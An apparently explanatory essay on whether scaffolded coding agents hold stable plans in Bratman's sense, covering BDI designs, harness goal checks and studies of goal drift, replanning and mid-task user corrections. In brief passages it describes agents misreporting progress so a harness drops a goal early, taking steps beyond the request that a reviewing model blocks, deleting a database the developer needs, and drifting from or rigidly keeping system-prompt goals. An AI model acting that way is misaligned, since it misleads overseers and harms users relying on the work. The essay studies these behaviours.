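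Step 6 violates strong consistency, since the developer can't switch back to a database that the agent has deleted. The model can easily find the conflict because the request and the plan are both in its context, but Bratman's condition requires a tendency to revise one of them. A plan can also include a step the agent can't carry out, such as checking the new database next week when nothing will restart the agent by then. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether models know which abilities their setup gives them. An agent that knows it can't return next week but still plans to do so violates strong consistency even if its steps don't conflict with each other.

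The harness gives the least help with filtering, even though it can block actions. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model reviews most actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. That might stop the agent from rewriting the search function, but only after the agent had considered the rewrite and chosen it. To pass the test, the model itself would have to ignore the slow search function or dismiss it because of the plan, without first working out whether the rewrite would be worthwhile.

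### Programmed and learned commitment

In belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, programmers build Bratman's distinctions into the agent's code, as in the 1988 design. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a BDI agent keeps an intention while certain conditions hold and reconsiders it when triggered, for example by new evidence or by a step whose requirements are no longer met.

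For the database task, a programmer might set a BDI agent to reconsider its plan only if a step fails three times or the developer changes her request. The slow search function triggers neither rule, so the agent never considers whether to rewrite it instead of continuing its current work. But if the function also let anyone look up borrowers' home addresses, that would deserve attention, and a BDI agent without a rule for it would keep copying records. A language model may well recognize the problem and tell the developer. Because it can respond to problems that no rule covers, though, it is also not guaranteed to ignore a function that is merely slow.

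On Bratman's account, people's commitment is mostly a matter of habit, so a habit that a model acquired in training could meet his conditions even if nobody programmed it. If the commitment is programmed, though, one can read the rules and know what the agent will do. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that intentions supplied by machine learning remain mostly implicit and lack transparency. In some of the systems it covers, the intentions are plain text, and in others they exist only within a language model's internal representations.

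Some designers combine the two approaches. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, in which a language model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions within a conventional BDI program. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends a similar division, in which the model drafts plans and explicit rules govern how the system adopts, monitors and revises them.

Claude Code has a feature that comes close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. The user types a command followed by a condition, such as "all the tests pass." Anthropic explains that after each turn, a separate model checks whether the condition holds. If not, the harness starts another turn. It drops the goal in these cases:

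- The second model judges that the condition holds.
- The second model judges that the condition can never hold.
- The user clears or replaces the goal.
- A turn fails because of an error that the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance.

The first two cases closely match conditions in the definition of a persistent goal. If the agent has the goal because the user wants it, clearing the goal corresponds to that reason no longer holding. No condition in the definition corresponds to an empty account.

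However, the definition concerns one agent's goals and beliefs, whereas here the harness stores the goal, one model does the work and another judges the result. The judging model reads only the conversation and can't run the tests, so a false report from the working model could lead the harness to drop the goal before it is met. The harness also stores only the end, not the steps, so it would keep the agent going even if the agent replaced its six steps with six new ones each turn.

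Programmers can also keep an agent from committing to its plans by making it reconsider each one just before acting. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, proposes a chatbot that plans future messages, such as one wishing a user luck on the morning of an interview. Ordinary software tracks the time and stores the messages, but it cannot send one until the chatbot has reconsidered it in light of everything that has happened since it was planned. This prevents the chatbot from wishing someone luck after the interview has been canceled, but it also means that no planned message has Bratman's kind of stability.

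### Whose goals, and for how long

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider coding agents under *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does. These agents break a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to follow the current plan. But they raise three complications and leave open whether the agents have these states.

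The agent's goals come from the user's prompt, but this matters less for intentions than for desires, because Bratman's tests concern what an agent does once it has an end. An employee who moves a database because her manager told her to still intends to move it. In the example, the developer supplied the goal, but the agent came up with the six steps itself. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies coding agents as delegated because they act under someone else's authority, and holds that an agent can be autonomous even if its goals came from outside.

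Another complication is that Claude Code carries only some information from one session to the next, so its beliefs only partly persist. A user can resume an old session with its history, and a new session loads the project's standing instructions and the first part of a file of notes that the model saved earlier. More importantly, an intention only has to last as long as the plan does. A woman who knew she would lose all her memories at midnight could still intend to go to the library that afternoon.

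Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that training gives models shallow dispositions, which vary with the prompt and do not amount to genuine deliberation about norms. Sensitivity to the prompt is a serious problem, because the database plan has little stability if the agent would abandon it when the developer phrased her request slightly differently. The lack of deliberation is not a serious problem, since Bratman doesn't expect people to deliberate about norms whenever they keep to a plan.

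Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the related worry that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's behavior. The first is that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would explain differences between sessions, but not why a plan collapses in the middle of one. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the variation. But a stable desire doesn't imply stable intentions. An agent that cared only about pleasing the developer might drop its plan as soon as she sounded impatient.

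### Whether a plan file is more than text

Even if the agent follows its plan, a critic can object that the plan is only text the model reads. A car's repair manual also contains steps for fixing the car, but the manual doesn't intend to fix it.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers replied to a similar objection about belief. They imagined a man, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, because the entry played the same role for him that memory plays for other people. He always has the notebook with him, consults it routinely and trusts what he finds. They also considered requiring that he had endorsed the entry earlier.

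If they are right, a plan written down outside the model can still count as an intention. But the plan file has to play the role of an intention, and how well it does so depends on how the agent stores and uses it.

Claude Code's standing instructions are more reliably available than Otto's notebook, because the harness includes them in every request. A plan in the conversation is available until the harness summarizes the conversation. If the plan is in a separate file, the model may have to open it, and an agent that failed to do so after a summary would be like Otto leaving his notebook at home. Even when the text is in the input, the network may give it little weight.

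Otto trusts his notebook by default, so he doesn't check the museum's address against a map each time. An agent would do the equivalent by starting from step 4 without reconsidering whether that step is a good idea. OpenAI's template encourages this with an instruction to proceed to the next milestone without asking the user what to do.

Trusting a stored plan too much causes a different problem, because the agent may follow a step it didn't decide on when it wrote the plan. Claude Code, for example, lets the user edit a proposed plan and add such a step before the agent carries it out. Someone could likewise write a false address in Otto's notebook. The agent might adopt the new step, but its intention would then begin when it reads the step, not when the user added it to the file.

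An experimenter can test whether a stored plan affects what the agent does by changing the plan, as researchers did with "rabbit." Suppose the plan is to store impossible dates as blanks. After a summary has removed the original discussion, the experimenter could change "store as blanks" to "move to a separate table" and see whether the agent does that instead. If it still stores blanks, the plan file was not guiding it.

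Some plans may exist mainly for people to look at. The code in docs.rs' *plan tool.rs*, apparently derived from Codex, defines a tool that lets a model record its plan. According to a comment in the code, the function "doesn't do anything useful" except give the model a structured way to write down its plan for other programs to display. The model can still read the plan as long as it stays in the conversation, so recording it may affect what the model does later.

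A plan that passes all these checks is still an intention only if the agent reading it is committed to it. OpenAI wants its plan files to be complete enough for a human novice to carry out. If the developer gave such a file to a friend, the friend would know how to move the database without intending to. In the terms of the 1988 design, she would have a recipe but no plan, although the words are identical. As with the cache, the intention must therefore be the stored text together with the way the agent uses it, including its disposition to treat the steps as decided.

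### Whether the harness does all the work

The opposite worry is that the harness makes the agent look committed when the model is not. Ferreira observes that a language model may reason fluently without keeping lasting commitments. A harness could hide this lack of commitment by showing the plan to the model at every turn, blocking departures from it, and restarting the model whenever it stops too soon.

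Suppose, for illustration, that a model without these supports keeps to its plan on 95 percent of turns, independently of what happens on other turns. It would complete 40 turns without departing from the plan only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 percent of the time. If the harness caught and reversed nine out of ten departures, the success rate per turn would rise to 99.5 percent, and the agent would complete 40 turns without an uncorrected departure 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 82 percent of the time. An observer who saw only the finished work would therefore overestimate how reliably the model itself keeps to a plan.

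Whether this matters depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole system, help from the harness counts in its favor, much as a person can keep to a plan by setting an alarm. But the system must also respond to good reasons for changing course. A harness that allowed only the next step on the list would force the agent to delete the old database at step 6, regardless of what the model had noticed about switching back, so the agent would persist only in the way the tram does. The harness can repeat the plan and block actions, but in current coding agents a model usually has to judge whether a surprise is important enough to change the plan.

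The recent decline of the to-do list is suggestive if the question is about the model itself. Anthropic's *Todo tracking* reports that Claude Code now offers its list tools by default only on older models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, because newer ones "track multi-step work without a written todo list." Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, reports that the plan tool in OpenAI's Codex is also off by default.

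Newer models evidently need less support of this kind. They still may not carry a plan internally, because they could reconstruct the next step each time from the conversation, which contains the request, their earlier remarks and the results of their work. To find out what the model contributes, researchers would have to hold this text fixed and remove the goal check, the list and the blocks one at a time. They could then offer the agent the slow search function and see whether it keeps using the database.

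## How well scaffolded agents keep, revise and drop their plans

An agent that carries out every step of its plan may still lack stability in Bratman's sense, because stability also requires the agent to revise or drop the plan when it learns something important enough. For example, the agent moving the library's loan records should carry on if it learns that a slightly faster database has come out, but stop if it learns that the library has canceled the move.

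Agents can go wrong here in several ways:

- *Drift:* the agent leaves its plan or goal for no good reason, for example by starting to tidy up unrelated code.
- *Needless replanning:* it reopens the plan over something minor, such as the faster database.
- *Stubborn persistence:* it goes on copying records after the library has canceled the move.

Counting how often an agent finishes its plan would catch most drift, but would treat stubborn persistence as a success.

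### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared *bold* agents, which rarely reconsider their plans, with *cautious* ones, which often do. They found that the best policy depends on how fast the world changes.

Suppose an agent is ten steps away from a hole it wants to fill, and deliberating takes as long as two steps. A bold agent, which deliberates only once, reaches the hole in the time it takes to walk 12 steps. A cautious agent, which deliberates before every step, takes as long as 30. If nothing changes, the bold agent fills more than twice as many holes in the same time. But if the hole closes after the first step, the bold agent walks the other nine steps needlessly, while the cautious agent notices almost at once.

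Neither agent has the stability Bratman describes, because each reconsiders on a fixed schedule, regardless of what has happened. The bold agent would ignore its hole closing just as it would ignore a slightly better hole nearby. An agent with good habits of reconsideration would reconsider when its hole closed, but not when a slightly better one appeared.

### A theory of when to repair, replan or give up

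Once something has gone wrong with a plan, an agent also has to decide how much of the plan to change. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, dated November 2026, works out the best choice between repairing the plan, making a new one and abandoning the goal. The theory uses these quantities:

- *V* is the value of completing the best plan still available, and *W* is the value of giving up, for instance by handing the task to a person.
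- *d* is the share of the plan that the agent has to recheck, from 0 to 1. It includes every step that depends on a broken one.
- *r*(*d*) is the cost of a repair, and *q*(*d*) is how much worse the repaired plan is than a new one. Both grow with the damage.
- *c* is the cost of making a new plan.
- *σ* is the *stability price*, the cost to other people and agents of each change to a plan that they rely on.

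If a repair makes *m*(*d*) changes to the plan and replanning makes *M*, the options are worth:

- Repair: *V* − *q*(*d*) − *r*(*d*) − *σm*(*d*)
- Replan: *V* − *c* − *σM*
- Abandon: *W*

The main result is that the agent should repair the plan when the damage is below a threshold depth. Above that threshold, it should replan, or abandon the goal if even a new plan is worth less than *W*. A larger penalty for changing the plan raises the threshold, because a new plan usually changes more than a repair does.

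Tewari's baseline numbers describe a plan of 30 actions, with *V* = 40, *c* = 3 and *M* = 24. Repair costs 6*d*^1.2, lowers the plan's quality by 8*d*^1.5 and makes 7.5*d* changes. They give these values:

| Share of plan affected | Repair, *σ* = 0 | Replan, *σ* = 0 | Repair, *σ* = 0.25 | Replan, *σ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.4 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 50% | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
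| 80% | 29.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

If nobody else relies on the plan, the agent should repair it only when the damage affects less than about 32 percent of it. With a stability penalty of 0.25, the threshold rises to about 65 percent. If abandoning the goal is worth 30, the agent never does so in this table. But at a penalty of 0.3, a new plan would be worth only 29.8, so the agent should abandon the goal when the damage is severe.

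The amount of rechecking also depends on how the plan's steps are connected. When one randomly chosen step breaks, the average number of steps to recheck is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. If the six steps in the database plan form a single chain, each depending on the one before, *R* is 15 and the agent has to recheck 3.5 steps on average. If they formed two independent chains of three, it would have to recheck an average of two. These figures are upper limits, because a repair such as setting aside the records with impossible dates can leave the later steps intact.

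The theory gives a more exact version of Bratman's two reasons for having plans. The effort of replanning corresponds to his point about limited time, and the stability price corresponds to coordination. Tewari shows that as making a new plan becomes almost effortless, coordination becomes the only reason to keep an old one. Language models can write a new plan in seconds, so an agent working alone might have little reason to keep its plan, whereas one whose plan a developer has approved would still have a strong reason.

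In a version with repeated disruptions, the best policy is to keep a slightly outdated plan that the agent would no longer choose if it were starting afresh. Bratman's theatergoer does the same when she buys her ticket without comparing the two evenings again. But repairs can accumulate until the agent should rebuild the plan. Even checking the damage takes effort, and is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does.

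Tewari ran no experiments on language-model agents. Tewari evaluated the basic model numerically 1.6 million times to check that the conclusions follow from its assumptions, but this doesn't test the assumptions themselves. For outside support, Tewari compares the theory with a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents by Yuan and colleagues. There, repair preserved 86 to 92 percent of an itinerary and replanning preserved 57 to 65 percent. Replanning did better only when several disruptions coincided and the strongest model did the replanning. These results fit the theory, but only loosely, because Tewari estimated none of the theory's quantities from the benchmark.

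### Agents that replan at every step

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested whether frequent replanning harms language-model agents. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, in two environments: a network the agent had to find its way through while seeing only part of it, and Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. They told the agent to write a new plan at every step, at longer intervals such as every second, fourth or eighth step, or never. They ran each version 100 times.

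In both environments, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. The agent that planned at every step also retraced its path most often in the network, which suggests that it kept changing its plans. This is the clearest evidence of the three that needless replanning does harm, but instability may not be the only cause. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that writing more plans also adds text to the model's input, which may distract it from what matters.

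The researchers also told models to plan only when necessary, but the models struggled to follow this instruction and often planned either always or never. So the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, first on examples that mixed steps with and without planning, then by rewarding success in Crafter and penalizing longer plans. As judged by another language model, the second stage raised the share of plans that the agent completed from 16 to 20 percent and the share that it appropriately replaced from 35 to 41 percent.

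The training therefore improved both sides of stability at once, though only slightly. The result also supports Bratman's view that stability depends more on habits than on deliberation about whether to deliberate, since training gave one of the models something like a habit even though these models could not reliably apply a rule about when to reconsider.

The scaffold limits what these results show about the model, because it deleted the old plan whenever the agent wrote a new one and kept at most 16 past observations. An agent that lost track of an earlier plan may have had no way to look it up.

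### Competing goals

Most research on what agents fail to stick to concerns goals rather than plans. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers then used emails and news articles to push it towards the other goal, without ever telling it to switch. They tested four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each run.

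The drift score is how far the pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent counts as 0.2. When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply in every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since few people who ask for profits want a manager to disregard everything else.

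In another version, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profits, which took over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Agents failed most often by keeping the polluting stocks they already held, despite instructions to sell them.

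Arike and colleagues call this drift too, but it looks more like stubborn persistence, because the agent carried on as before when its instructions called for a change. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler. When the filler was a single long message repeating one token, most drift scores were much lower than after real trading, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their past behavior, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that imitates its past behavior will look committed to its plan as long as the plan requires it to keep doing the same thing.

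### Newer models and an inherited record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with newer models and 10 variations of most runs. When the only pressure came from emails and news, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds.

The researchers then made the test harder in two ways. In one, a model took over the fund after GPT-4o mini had run it for 30 rounds and drifted from its goal. In the other, a model ran the fund for profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. The table compares the results.

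| Model | Ignores pressure from emails and news | Corrects the drift it inherits | Follows the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Yes | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Yes | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Yes | No, usually drifts further | Yes |
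| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Yes | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No, usually drifts further | No |

The first and last columns together come closer to testing stability than either does alone. Bratman's condition calls for an agent that resists pressure but follows a new goal when its instructions change. The two GPT models did both. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude without reasoning resisted the emails but also failed to respond to the new instructions, so their behavior was rigid rather than stable. However, these models may not have detected the change, because the researchers altered the system prompt without announcing it.

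That pattern still does not show that they had a plan, since they could have worked out what to do from the instructions again each quarter. In the middle column, several models continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes, although a new manager who inherits a badly run fund has no commitment to her predecessor's mistakes. If a record of someone else's choices can influence an agent this much, its apparent commitment to its own plans may also be imitation of whatever its record contains.

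The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models resisted drift, and most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. But the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, and the pressure to drift came partly from the deaths of critically ill patients who had to wait. Menon and colleagues count resistance as success, though on Bratman's account those deaths could be a serious reason to reconsider. Their score measures obedience to the system prompt, so an agent can score well by keeping a goal it should reconsider.

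### Users who change their minds

A change of mind by the user is a clearer reason for an agent to change course, because the agent adopted its goal on the user's behalf. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this in April 2026 with 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding places on a map. The user interrupted when the agent was about 60 percent of the way through, and did one of three things:

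- *Addition:* the user added a requirement.
- *Revision:* the user corrected a mistake in the request.
- *Retraction:* the user withdrew a requirement.

The researchers measured how often the agent satisfied the final request within a given number of further actions. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks within 10 actions and 55 percent within 30. Within 30 actions, the other five models ranged from about 23 percent (Mistral Large 3) to 44 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

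For comparison, Zou and colleagues also scored agents that never received the correction. Most of these agents almost never satisfied the corrected request, while Opus, when it did receive the correction, succeeded more than half the time within about 15 actions. So the better agents do revise their plans when given a good reason.

It is harder to tell how many of the failures came from stubborn persistence. Web tasks are difficult, and an agent may accept the correction and then fail for another reason. A comparison with agents that knew the full request from the start would help to separate these causes. Opus failed 73 of the tasks with additions both with and without the update, and the update turned success into failure in only one.

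Interruptions also made some agents write more. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 1,700 extra tokens per task. On tasks that it failed both with and without the update, it wrote about 2,600 extra. Zou and colleagues interpret this as prolonged but unproductive replanning. Opus wrote only about 140 extra tokens per task, so an agent can take in a new requirement without reconsidering its whole plan.

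### Deciding which results to keep

When a user revises a request, an agent should keep whatever work is still valid. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, September 2026) describes an agent that has searched for hotels, narrowed the list by location and then narrowed it by rating. If the user says "also check the reviews," all of this work remains useful. If the user would now rather be near the airport, the agent has to redo the location step and then the rating step, because the rating step started from the wrong list of hotels.

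Agents that judge each step separately tend to miss this last point. The user has not changed the required rating, so the rating step seems unaffected. Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement must either keep some outdated results or discard some that are still good.

Chowdhury compared three ways of using a language model to make these decisions, and scored each by the share of the possible savings over starting again that it achieved. The table gives the scores for 188 artificial plans and, in brackets, the number of outdated results each method wrongly reused.

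| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step by its own requirement | 28% (30) | 0% (0) | 4% (1) |
| Judge each step, knowing whether its inputs are still valid | 52% (2) | 60% (17) | 15% (0) |
| Identify what changed once, then let a program trace the effects | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

In the last method, the model only has to understand the user, and ordinary software does the rest. Its score fell to 90 percent on a travel-planning benchmark where users expressed their changes of mind more naturally. The method also requires a complete record of which steps depend on which requirements. Chowdhury generated the changes of mind instead of collecting them from real users.

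The result matters for Bratman's consistency condition because an agent that checks its commitments one by one can approve each of them even when it cannot carry them all out together. The scaffold can make up for this weakness in the model, but then the consistency belongs to the whole system.

In another of Chowdhury's experiments, GPT-5 had to finish tasks after the request changed, in 120 runs. When the agent kept its completed work and full message history, it succeeded 11 percent of the time, no better than when it started again. When it kept the same work but received only a short account of what it had done and what remained, it succeeded 52 percent of the time. The model was the same in both cases, so much of the failure came from the information the scaffold gave it. This fits with the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found, in which a long record also led capable models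 to drift. But the model is partly responsible too, since one that handled irrelevant history better would need less help from the scaffold.

### Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map

Unlike these studies, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The agent saw a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

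The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's hidden states. The probes identified up to about 75 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the agent's wrong moves were right according to the reconstructed map. For example, an agent that represents the goal one column too far to the left may go left when it should go up. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore be mistakes about where things are. However, the reconstructed maps are only approximate, and the agent's moves matched the best route on the real map more often than the best route on the reconstructed one.

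They also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its hidden states. A probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. For longer sequences, accuracy fell after the reasoning. Before it, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. The reasoning seems to have prepared the model for its next move but left it less prepared for those that followed.

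We would not expect this if reasoning ended with the model settling on a route. The goal's position also became harder to read after the reasoning, which counts against a partial plan that fixes only the destination. The agent doesn't need a lasting internal plan in this task because it sees the whole map at every move and can work out the route again. Success in the task is therefore poor evidence of stability.

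It is also unclear whether these representations guide the agent. When the researchers replaced hidden states with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the choice of move changed only if they replaced every layer at once, and only if they did so at the positions of the map or immediately before the move. The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B uses an internal plan is therefore weaker than the evidence that Leela does.

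### Skipped steps, conflicting commitments and side tasks

The same grid experiments provide the most direct evidence on means-end coherence. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The agent had to take a necessary step that was not the goal, though it did not have to discover the means, because the system prompt explained what the key and door were for.

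The investment agents failed a comparable test. After the goal changed from low emissions to profits, several models in Menon and colleagues' study identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had bought for the old one. The instructions told them to switch immediately and to use the whole budget, including the stocks they already held. This is close to the incoherence Bratman describes, since the agent has an end, has been told what that end requires and when, and does not act on it. However, the agents may not have understood that they had to sell. When the researchers left the requirement about existing stocks out of the prompt, GPT-5 mini did much worse, so at least one model had trouble working out the means for itself.

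There is less evidence on consistency. None of these experiments tests whether an agent given two plans that each look reasonable but cannot both succeed will revise one of them. The outdated results in Chowdhury's study come closest, but the conflict there arises because the user changed the request. The database plan, whose last step conflicts with the developer's request, would be a suitable test.

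The grid agent was poor at filtering out distractions. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75 percent were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71 percent compared with 76 percent).

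These figures show which options the agent took, not which ones it considered, so they do not test Bratman's filter directly. Menon and colleagues saw more relevant behavior in preliminary tests, when their investment experiment still included distracting questions from coworkers. They dropped the questions because these often led to long exchanges without causing much drift. The agents apparently kept to their goal while spending time on unrelated matters. Menon and colleagues did not measure this further, and none of the other experiments measures how much deliberation an agent spends on options its plan has already ruled out.
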